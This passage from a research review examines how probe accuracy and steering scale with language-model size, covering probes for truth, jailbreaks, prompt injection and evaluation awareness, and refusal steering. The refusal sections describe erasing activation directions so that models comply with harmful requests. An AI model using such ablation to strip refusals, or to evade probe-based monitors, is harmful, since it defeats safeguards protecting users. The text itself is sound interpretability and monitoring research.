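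- D√N is 10,000 × 2.65 ≈ 26,500, so the fraction is 3,400 / 29,900 ≈ 0.114.
- The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 ≈ 0.144.

The real model did somewhat worse. It needed about 16,000 labels to bring its measured error down to 0.15, and it never reached 0.10, even with a million. Across all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the formula is typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

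The square root comes from the halfway points in the table below. Wu and Wei estimated a halfway point for each model separately, then fitted a line to the logarithms of these points, which gave a slope of −0.51 for the all-layer probe.

| Qwen2.5 model | Halfway point, all-layer | Halfway point, last-token | Labels to reach E = 0.20, all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 1,788 | 310,000 |
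| 1.5B | 2,036 | 395 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 975 | 127 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 99 | 6,200 |
| 14B | 846 | 65 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 63 | 4,700 |
| 72B | 243 | 15 | 480 |

With a million labels, the all-layer probe has a lower error on the 32B model than on the 3B model. But the probe needs fewer labels to reach an error of 0.20 on the 3B model than on the 7B or 32B. Someone with 4,000 labels would reach that error on the 3B model but not on the 32B, and could conclude that truth becomes harder to read with size.

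The last-token probe's halfway point falls at every step, to about 15 labels at 72B. (Wu and Wei tested no fewer than 32, so this is an extrapolation.) But after the halfway point its error falls more slowly than the formula allows, so they add a constant g for steepness:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

On Qwen2.5, B is 304 and g is 0.61. Getting from 50% to 90% of the way to the floor takes about 37 times as many labels at this g, compared with 9 times as many at g = 1. A small labelled set is therefore enough for a usable last-token probe, particularly in a large model, but it gives little information about the floor.

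The √N dependence is less general than the rest of the formula. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent on N instead of fixing it at 0.5, it ranged from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5 for the all-layer probe on truth. A single exponent fitted to all five families was 0.47, and removing model size from the label term made the fit clearly worse. So larger models need fewer labels, but how quickly the number falls with size depends on the family.

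### How much the rate varies

Error also falls with size in the other four families, and for both probes. These are the results on truth with a million labels, where "per doubling" is the number that multiplies the error each time the model doubles in size:

| Family | Sizes tested | α, all-layer | Per doubling | α, last-token | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 (0.8B to 9B) | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
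| Gemma-4 | 4 (E2B to 31B) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 (0.5B to 72B) | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 (7B and 32B) | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 (3B to 14B) | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

For the all-layer probe, halving the error would take a model about 5.5 times as large in Qwen3.5 and nearly 800 times as large in Ministral-3. But some of the exponents behind these estimates are uncertain. Wu and Wei tested how much the exponent depends on the choice of models by fitting the law to short runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. For the all-layer probe, pairs of sizes gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, with the larger model having the higher error in one pair, and runs of three gave 0.10 to 0.28. The estimates became stable only when the largest model in a run was about ten times the size of the smallest. The low all-layer exponents of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3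 could therefore be due to which sizes their developers happened to release. Ministral-3's last-token result is harder to explain this way, because every Qwen2.5 run of three gave an exponent of at least 0.19 for that probe.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear which parameter count should define their size. Wu and Wei found that such a model's error falls between the errors that its family's trend line predicts for its active and total parameter counts. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, is about as readable as an ordinary model with 13 billion would be on that line. A Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, is about as readable as an ordinary model with 15 billion.

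Instruction tuning lowers the error without changing the trend much. The last-token probe's error on truth with 100,000 labels was 0.60 to 0.87 times as high in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models as in the base models, and the exponent was 0.30 rather than 0.27.

The task matters about as much as the family. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, the fitted size law gives:

| Task | Per doubling | Fitted error at 0.5B | Fitted error at 72B | Largest miss |
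|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.154 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Truth | 0.86 | 0.172 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | 0.199 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 0.145 | 0.064 | 0.023 |

Plain harmful requests quickly become easier to detect as models grow, but the improvement is about half as fast when the same requests are wrapped in a jailbreak or placed in an agent's data. The label law also fits less well on some tasks. On general harm and prompt injection, the fit for the all-layer probe also requires the steepness constant, with values of about 0.4.

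The size law fits policy violation least well, with an average miss of 0.016 compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other tasks. Policy violation also improves least in other model families. In Gemma-4 the exponent is 0.04, so doubling the model's size removes less than 3% of the error. Wu and Wei suspect that the labels are noisy, because this dataset mixes human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models.

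Label noise would flatten the line in a predictable way. If a share ε of the test labels were wrong at random, a probe with true error E would have a measured error of

ε + (1 − 2ε)·E

If 5% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect probe would score 0.05, and larger models should not be able to get below that limit. Wu and Wei fitted a curve that allows for such a limit and estimated it at 0.002 for policy violation on Qwen2.5, with an interval from 0 to 0.023. Random errors in the test labels could therefore explain some of the slow improvement, but probably not most of it. Whether a clause covers a piece of content may simply be harder to read from activations.

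Error falls with model size for both probes in all 30 combinations of task and model family. This consistency is stronger evidence that readability improves with size than any single exponent is. Later sections cover whether wider activations or better knowledge of the facts explains the fall, and how well the scaling laws predict error in models larger than those used to fit them.

Some information instead becomes readable abruptly as models grow. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether probes can recover an association that the prompt sets up. In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, probe accuracy ends near chance. From 1 billion parameters up, it is between 0.65 and 0.71 and improves little further, so a power law fitted across the jump would not describe accuracy on either side of it.

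### The claimed law for evaluation awareness

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that probes for evaluation awareness improve with model size, following a power law across four model families. They built a difference-of-means direction at every layer from 203 contrastive prompts, such as a question about whether the model is undergoing an evaluation. They scored each direction on 400 other prompts, some typical of tests and some of deployment. For each model, they used the largest distance between a direction's AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

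According to the abstract, the study covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Outside the Qwen family, the paper names ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend within a family. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous and earlier work had suggested that its training data contained test material. In their appendix, Qwen's scores do not rise with size, and excluding a family that does not fit the law makes it difficult to call the law general.

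The smoothed trend line through the scores rises, but it has no reported exponent or measure of fit, so it could follow a power law, a logarithm or several other curves.

A rising power law also cannot hold indefinitely for this score, because the distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5. Suppose the distance were 0.2 at 8 billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion. The power law through those points would reach 0.5, a perfect probe, at about 1.1 trillion parameters and predict impossible scores beyond that. A power law can still summarise the sizes measured, but the trend must eventually fall below it, and data well below the maximum don't show where.

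Wu and Wei's law for error doesn't have this problem at large sizes, because the error it predicts approaches zero without crossing it. But the law fails at small sizes. For truth in Qwen2.5, it predicts an error above 0.5, which is worse than guessing, for models with fewer than about 3.5 million parameters.

Measuring the distance from 0.5 also discards the sign. A direction that ranked every deployment prompt above every test prompt would get the maximum score, even though its ranking was backwards. Truth probes sometimes reverse in this way on a new kind of statement.

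Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used to report the score inflates that score, though perhaps not by much. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures this bias on a different set of probing tasks and finds that picking the best of 12 layers raises accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, with no consistent tendency to favour deeper models. The bias could be larger for evaluation awareness, which was tested on only 400 prompts, but it is unlikely to create a strong trend with model size by itself.

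*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, using a similar method with more sizes per family. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC was 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.791 at 1.5 billion, 0.792 at 3 billion, 0.690 at 7 billion, 0.754 at 14 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the main reason for leaving that family out.

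Apart from Qwen, Manek tested different models from Chaudhary and colleagues, so Gemma 3 could follow a trend that Gemma 2 does not. But a law that holds across model families should not reverse between two generations of Gemma.

It is also unclear how much either set of scores reflects awareness. In Manek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best probe reads the input to the first layer, where each token's activation is just its embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token before processing the context. Manek built the directions from activations at the answer token, "A" or "B", so a direction found at this layer can reflect little more than the difference between two letters. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.754, probably because the test and deployment prompts use different words. Minimal pairs like Wu and Wei's would remove most of those differences, but neither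 study of evaluation awareness used them for its test prompts.

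## Could the improvement come from the probe rather than the model?

Larger models have wider activations, so a linear probe on a larger model has more weights. On Qwen2.5 models, a probe that reads one layer has 896 weights at 0.5 billion parameters and 8,192 at 72 billion. Larger models also store more facts, which makes statements about those facts easier to classify, whatever format the model stores them in. Either difference could lower probe error even if the model's representations are no more linear. Extra width alone does not explain the published improvements, but the additional facts could account for much of the improvement on factual statements.

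### How much a wide probe can memorise

Three points on a flat surface can carry the labels "true" and "false" in eight ways, and unless the points lie on one line, a straight line can separate the classes in all eight. With four points, a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings, and with six points, 32 of the 64. Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (the equivalent of a line in higher dimensions). The share of labellings that a linear probe with a threshold can fit perfectly is

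P(at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin)

A linear probe in d dimensions can fit every labelling of n points up to n = d + 1, and exactly half of them at n = 2(d + 1), or about twice as many points as dimensions. When d is large, the share it can fit drops abruptly around n = 2(d + 1). With 8,192 dimensions, a probe can fit about 99.9% of the labellings of 16,000 points but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 16,800.

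Marks and Tegmark's 1,496 city statements are far fewer than the activation dimensions of both LLaMA-2 7B (4,096) and 70B (8,192). If the activations are in general position, a probe on either model could therefore fit any labelling of the statements, even one chosen by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training statements would not be evidence that either model represents truth. Held-out accuracy is informative because coin-toss labels contain no pattern, so a probe that has memorised them still gets only about half of new statements right, however many weights it has.

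The LLaMA-2 transfer results and the fitted probe laws both come from held-out examples, so memorising random labels can't explain them. But greater width could still help by giving the probe more features from which to predict the real labels. In Qwen2.5, width grows roughly as the 0.44 power of the parameter count, so their effects are hard to separate. When Wu and Wei predicted the all-layer probe's error on models left out of the fit, width worked about as well as parameter count across all six tasks, and better on truth alone.

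Comparing models of equal width is more informative, because the probe then has the same number of weights in each. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B both have 5,120 dimensions. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the last-token probe's exponent on truth was at least 0.14 in every pair. That implies an error at least 10% lower on the 32B model than on the 14B. Width also stays fixed while a model trains. In OLMo-3 7B, the same probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model.

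The all-layer probe has a further advantage in larger models, which usually have more layers for it to read. Wu and Wei therefore compared three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers. In every pair, the larger model's error was lower on all six tasks, by about 30% on average.

### Random labels and untrained models

Held-out tests don't rule out every kind of memorising, because words from the training data can reappear in the test data. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this problem in 2019. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The control task instead gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can then succeed on new sentences only by recognising words and recalling their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its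 accuracy on the control task.

A researcher comparing model sizes would need to run the control at every size. Suppose (with invented numbers) that accuracy rises from 0.80 in a small model to 0.90 in a large one, while control accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is 0.20 in both models, so the improvement might only mean that the probe can memorise words more easily from wider activations.

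Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but the design of their data makes them less necessary. The truth test uses relations that are absent from the training data, and every false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so memorising which answers are usually true doesn't help. The text still contains some cues. In statements about people's given names, a classifier that sees only the text of a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85, presumably because the right name often resembles part of the full name. In the general harm data, even after corrections, there are 7,377 more pairs with "never" only in the harmful half than pairs with it only in the harmless half.

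Another baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. It still combines its inputs in complicated nonlinear ways, and if it is wide enough, a linear probe can read many properties from these random combinations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) proves a version of this. In their result, the number of random features that suffices grows in proportion to the number of quantities the probe has to read, and also grows with the complexity of those quantities as functions of the input.

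Their experiments with vision models show that comparing models by size can be misleading without this baseline. They trained linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the probes' R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 with pretrained weights and from 0.45 to 0.74 with random ones, so the advantage of pretraining shrank from 0.41 to 0.17. A probe on the raw pixels of shrunken images reached 0.995, higher than the probes on any of the models.

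Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found that untrained language models benefited much less from size than trained ones. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text, froze the transformer layers, and fitted a linear readout to find the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. They scored the readout by F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, out of 100.

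| Parameters, excluding embeddings | F1, untrained | F1, pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 14.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 18.1 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 18.6 |

The pretrained models gain 8.3 points with size, while the untrained ones gain only 1.9, so random features explain little of the improvement. But Griffiths and Musolesi trained the token embeddings along with the readout in both conditions, so these scores don't come from a linear probe on fixed activations. Their largest model is also much smaller than the smallest Qwen2.5.

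Wu and Wei probed 59 models but no untrained ones. The missing baseline probably matters little for truth. A network with random weights has not learned which branch of the military someone served in, so a probe on it should be near chance apart from surface cues. In Qwen2.5, a probe on the first layer has an error of 0.40 to 0.48 at every size, even though that layer is as wide as the ones where the probe works well. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations in LLaMA-2 is also hard to attribute to random features. The baseline could matter more for harmful requests, because their labels can depend on individual words, which an untrained network passes along. A probe on an untrained network might therefore do well above chance and improve with width. Without that measurement, it's unclear how much of the steep improvement on general harm comes from training.

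### Knowing more, or storing it differently

A truth probe can't succeed on a fact that the model doesn't know. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a probe reads truth perfectly whenever the model knows the fact, and gives every other statement a middling score that carries no information. Let k be the share of facts that the model knows. The probe can then rank a true statement below a false one only when the model knows neither fact, and it does so half of the time:

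E = (1 − k)² / 2

For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, the fitted error on truth falls from 0.172 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.058 at 72 billion. Under this formula, a rise in k from 41% to 66% would produce the whole improvement, with no change in how the model represents what it knows. That rise is plausible for facts as obscure as who operated a particular Canadian warship.

Testing only facts that both the small model and the large one answer correctly is one way to separate the two explanations. The sycophancy data come close to such a test, because Wu and Wei kept a fact only if the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B answered "yes" to the true version and "no" to the false one. The error on these facts still falls from 0.154 to 0.020, a steeper fall than on the full truth data. If knowledge of the facts explained the whole improvement, the error should have started low and stayed flat.

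This is the best evidence that the improvement isn't only a matter of knowledge, but the filter is weak. About 72,000 pairs passed it, compared with about 576,000 in the truth data. A model that ignored the facts and said "yes" at random 85% of the time would pass a similar share. Smaller models could therefore have guessed many of the retained facts that larger models actually know. A stricter test would be to ask every model about each fact in several phrasings and keep only the facts that all of them consistently get right.

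Nonlinear probes test the format more directly. If small models store truth in a curved form that larger models straighten out, a small neural network should beat a linear probe by more on the small models. If only knowledge grows, both kinds of probe should improve together. In practice, small networks had almost no advantage over linear probes, either on Wu and Wei's truth data or on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates. So there is little sign that readability improves because curved representations become straight. The falling error shows that simple probes can extract more information from larger models, which is a weaker claim than "the format became more linear". (A more powerful nonlinear probe, or one that reads several layers, might still find information that these small networks missed.)

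The location of the information seems to change with model size. With 10,000 labels, a probe that reads the last 64 tokens, with a learned weight for each, has a lower error than one that reads only the last token, by 0.046 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.040 in 7B and 0.025 in 32B. Part of the last-token probe's improvement may therefore come from information becoming more concentrated at the last token.

A higher R² in Gurnee and Tegmark's results for places and dates could mean that a larger model represents this information more linearly, or only that it knows where more places are. This is less of a problem for the alignment of LLaMA-2's two number-comparison directions because that alignment doesn't depend on factual knowledge, although larger models may be better at comparing numbers.

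### How much of the activation does a concept explain?

A probe can pass all of these tests while reading a small part of a representation that is mostly about something else. Kutluozen and colleagues describe two kinds of representation that are compatible with a successful probe. In what they call a linear world model, the probed factors account for most of the variation in the activations:

a = Wz + μ + ε

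Here z lists the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and the remainder ε is small. In a "kernel machine", a linear probe can still recover z, but most of the variance lies in directions the probe does not use. Kutluozen and colleagues simulated both cases with networks whose input was a complicated function of two factors. At a width of 1,024, linear probes recovered the factors almost perfectly from both a trained and an untrained network. In a three-dimensional plot, the trained network's activations formed a flat sheet, while the untrained network's formed a saddle.

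They propose three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity predicts the activations from the factors and measures the share of variance explained. If two factors with variance 1 each sit alongside 1,000 unrelated dimensions with variance 0.1 each, a probe can recover the factors perfectly even though they explain only 2/102 of the variance, or about 2%. Two factors can never explain more variance than the first two principal components, so it helps to also report the result as a fraction of that maximum. Spectral concentration measures how closely linear functions of the factors match the leading components. Transfer tests whether a probe trained on scenes in one visual style works on another.

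The table shows results for the three pretrained DINOv3 models. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the new style.

| Model | Width | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Probes decode positions better in the larger models, but positions explain less of the variance in activations (reverse R²), and transfer stays level. In models with random weights, reverse R² is only about 0.02 and transfer is at most 0.10, so pretraining does add structure, though the pretrained models are still far from having a linear world model. In the simulation, penalising large weights during training raised reverse R² from 0.79 to nearly 1 without changing how well a probe worked.

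Reverse predictivity can also wrongly rank an untrained model above a trained one. On simple images of single shapes, it was 0.61 for an untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained one. The position and size of the shape can account for much of the variation between such images, and a random network's representations vary in a similar way if they stay close to the input.

Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work, where reverse predictivity will be harder to interpret. Truth is one of many things that affect a language model's activations, so outside uniform templates like Marks and Tegmark's, it would explain only a small share of them even if the model represented it perfectly linearly. The LLaMA-2 truth directions have passed a version of the transfer test, but neither those results nor the fitted probe laws include reverse predictivity. Kutluozen and colleagues also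 expect that steering with directions from representations that fail the diagnostics will work on familiar inputs but become less effective when the inputs shift or combine concepts in new ways. They have not tested this.

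## What does not become more linear as models grow?

Steering does not reliably work better in larger models. In LLaMA-2, its effect on refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, shrank as models grew. In Pythia, its effect on simple factual concepts showed no steady trend. Neither experiment matched steering strength across sizes, so neither is conclusive. Refusal also seems to involve more directions in larger models, so any single direction describes it less completely. Studies reach different conclusions about how much size affects the overall shape of a model's activations, and most provide little evidence about concept directions.

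### Steering across model sizes

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B towards and away from refusal. They used multiple-choice questions that pair a harmful request with two replies, one that refuses and one that complies. For each layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of reply as a steering vector. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's probability of choosing the refusal.

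Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, and its peak effect shrank with size. Ali and colleagues summarise the peak effect y in a model with x billion parameters as

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the fall happens between the two smaller models. The curve also has three adjustable constants and only three points to fit, so it could have matched many other declines and can't be used to predict values at sizes that Ali and colleagues didn't test.

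Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows the intervention. But the change in probability also depends on how often the model refuses without steering. Suppose that steering always adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing. A model that refuses half of the time would then refuse 73% of the time, a gain of 23 points, while a model that refuses 95% of the time would gain only 3. Subtracting 1 from the second model's log-odds would lower its refusal rate by 7.5 points. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it at all three sizes, and they also suggest that safety training leaves less room to increase refusal. If the larger models refused more often to begin with, the same change in log-odds would look smaller in them when measured in probability.

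Steering strength is another problem, because it may have differed between models. Ali and colleagues set the length of each vector from the average distance between the two choices' activations in that model's own data, and they didn't try a range of strengths. If that distance is smaller in the 70B model, relative to the length of its activations, their method steers it more weakly.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared five Pythia models on 23 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". To steer a model toward one answer, Billa added the difference between the two answers' mean activations to the model's activations on prompts with the other answer, then measured how much the target answer's probability rose. Billa also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to activations from earlier layers, to measure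 how often the correct answer was already the top token.

| Pythia model | Mean peak logit-lens accuracy | Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | Mean rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 |

Billa counts a concept as steerable if its logit-lens accuracy exceeds 0.1 at some layer, regardless of what adding the vector does. The number of concepts that meet this criterion appears to grow with model size. The last column, which measures steering itself, is highest for the 410M model. Billa reports a 3.4-fold increase from the smallest model to the largest, but the increase disappears when the 160M model is left out.

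As with the truth probes, part of the rise in logit-lens accuracy may occur only because larger models answer more prompts correctly. Across five broader sets of prompts, logit-lens accuracy in Gemma 2 2B was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 on the rest.

As with LLaMA-2, the length of each Pythia model's vector came from that model's own activations, so these two experiments don't show whether steerability rises or falls with size. The earlier interventions on truth are also inconclusive, because logistic-regression directions had more effect at 70B than at 13B while difference-of-means directions showed no consistent change.

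### What a fair comparison would need

Matching steering strength across models is difficult because more strength doesn't always mean more effect. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how strength affects next-token probabilities and found that some effects rise and then fall as strength increases. They checked their predictions on eleven language models. Suppose that a small model responds most at strength 1 and a large one at strength 2. Testing both at strength 1 would favour the small model even if their best results were identical, and testing both at strength 2 would reverse the ranking.

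One remedy is to try several strengths in each model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and plots the gap between the logits of the two answers against the multiplier. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) Using logits also avoids the problem with models that start near 0 or 100%. But a multiplier of 1 can still push one model harder than another.

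Comparing the best effect each model achieves for a fixed amount of disturbance to its unrelated predictions would be fairer than comparing effects at a fixed multiplier. Billa divides the rise in the target's probability by how much the same vector disturbs the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Billa calculated this ratio for three models from different families, but not across the Pythia sizes.

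Averages can also hide failures. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that effects vary widely between prompts, that some concepts cannot be steered, and that some vectors produce the opposite of the intended behaviour. An average rise of 0.1 could come from a small gain on every prompt or from large gains on most prompts and losses on the others. Neither comparison of model sizes gives the share of prompts on which steering backfires, so they don't show whether larger models are easier to control reliably.

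High probe accuracy at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering will work there. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa found that linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, while steering at early layers did nothing. On prompts that continue a sequence, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the target answer, "November", by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probe accuracies may be less impressive than they look, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had that answer. If the probe's task was to pick those out, as Billa's description suggests, always answering "no" would score 98%. The experiment still shows that the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be a poor place to steer.

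### Refusal along several directions

Earlier work on refusal found a single direction whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more such directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made the model comply with harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

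They then searched for sets of vectors that are perpendicular to one another and whose mixtures also work. For N such vectors b₁, …, b_N, the mixtures are

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N·b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

Together these mixtures form a cone. The weights can't be negative, because −b₁ would push the model away from refusing. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it, erased each one from the model's activations, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

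Larger models seem to support cones with more dimensions. In Qwen 2.5 models of every size, the least effective directions got worse as the cone gained dimensions, but they did so faster in smaller models. This comparison avoids the problem of matching strengths because it erases directions instead of adding vectors. But it covers only one model family and one behaviour, and it compares how quickly success rates fall rather than counting the dimensions in each model.

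The same pattern could also appear if refusal depended on only one direction. Erasing a vector at an angle φ to that direction would remove a share cos²φ of the activation's component along it. For N perpendicular vectors, these shares add up to at most 1, so each vector removes on average at most 1/N of the refusal signal, which is half for two vectors and a fifth for five. A mixture from the middle of the cone could still point along the true direction and remove the whole signal. The search would then find cones that work in the middle and fail at the edges, and the edges would get worse as dimensions are added. Wollschläger and colleagues do observe that the edges tend to fail first. A larger model could therefore seem to have more refusal dimensions only because it stops refusing after losing a smaller share of the signal.

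Other experiments in the same paper show that a single direction can't fully explain refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions independent if erasing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that are independent of the standard difference-of-means direction, and erasing any one of them made models comply more often than erasing a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing these directions together increased compliance more than erasing them one at a time, and erasing four or more increased it more than erasing the standard direction. So refusal has several separable parts even in a 2B model. Their claim about model size is based on the cones, though, and doesn't establish whether the number of independent directions also grows.

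Wollschläger and colleagues suggest width as a possible reason for the trend, since activations have 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B Qwen model and 5,120 in the 14B. Five perpendicular directions fit easily into either, so if width is the reason, it probably helps indirectly, by leaving more directions that affect refusal without disturbing other things the model represents.

These findings are consistent with refusal being linear, since each direction in a cone works by ordinary vector arithmetic. But they change what a low abstraction score means, because two edges of the same cone have c = 0 by construction, yet erasing either one reduces refusal. Perpendicular refusal directions found in two contexts could therefore be two parts of one mechanism, and that would be more likely in a larger model if the trend in Qwen 2.5 is real.

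### Curved paths

A concept may also vary along a curve. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle. A straight line between two days a quarter of a circle apart passes inside the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.71 of the radius from the centre. An activation moved halfway along that line would land where no day lies, and the later layers might not handle it well.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid this. It maps activations into a new space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, moves them along the difference of means there, and maps the result back. The straight line in the new space corresponds to a curve among the original activations. On artificial data spread over part of a sphere, the method kept closer to the data than straight steering, and its advantage grew as the sphere became more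 tightly curved. Raval and colleagues report that it also outperformed straight steering across several behaviours, including power-seeking answers, on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

Their direct evidence that the activations are curved is weaker. They trained small networks called variational autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates. Then, for random pairs of points, they compared the length of the shortest path measured in activation space with the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. They interpret ratios far from 1 as evidence against linearity, but the ratio as defined can also differ from 1 because of stretching without any bending. Suppose the network converts compressed coordinates into activations by doubling the first and leaving the second alone. The ratio is then 2 for pairs that differ only in the first coordinate and 1 for pairs that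 differ only in the second, even though nothing is curved.

The two language models come from different developers, so comparing them doesn't show whether curvature changes with size. One could test this by running both kinds of steering on models of several sizes from one family and checking whether the curved method's advantage shrinks as the models grow.

### The overall shape of the activations

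Some studies of scale measure the overall arrangement of activations without labelling any concepts. Such a measure can change a lot while concept directions stay the same, because a concept that a probe detects accurately may account for very little of the variation in activations. For example, if text length caused most of the variation, doubling its effect would greatly change the overall arrangement without changing the direction that represents truth.

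The strongest reported effect of size is in Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026). Xu tested whether distances between activations match distances in the subspace used by the model's final readout more closely than distances in random subspaces. In Pythia models with at most 1,024 activation dimensions (410M parameters or fewer), this match weakened in the late layers during training, even as the models' predictions kept improving. Models with at least 2,048 dimensions (1B parameters or more in Pythia) kept the match.

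In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from the readout, and removing them restored the match. So the structure useful for prediction was still there, hidden by larger variation. A trained probe can learn to ignore such variation, but cosines between difference vectors are computed without any such correction. If activations along the dominant directions also differ between a concept's two classes, they could raise or lower c in the late layers of a small model. The finding is therefore somewhat relevant to concept directions, although Xu didn't measure any.

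It is now unclear whether the claim about size still stands, because Xu has rewritten the paper around a different result. The new version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), examines ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and its main text no longer contains the claim. Instead, it shows why the distance the logits move can be a poor guide to how much the prediction changes. Suppose a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass" as the next word. Raising one logit by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and changes the prediction by about ε²/2, measured by KL divergence. Making the same change to two very unlikely words moves the logits just as far but barely affects the prediction.

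Xu found that the final activation contains directions that the readout amplifies least. Moving along them changes the logits less than moving equally far in a random direction, but in every model tested it changed the prediction several times as much as the random move did, on average. Steering vectors of equal length can therefore have very different effects depending on their directions, so matching lengths across model sizes would not be enough to match strength, at least at the final layer.

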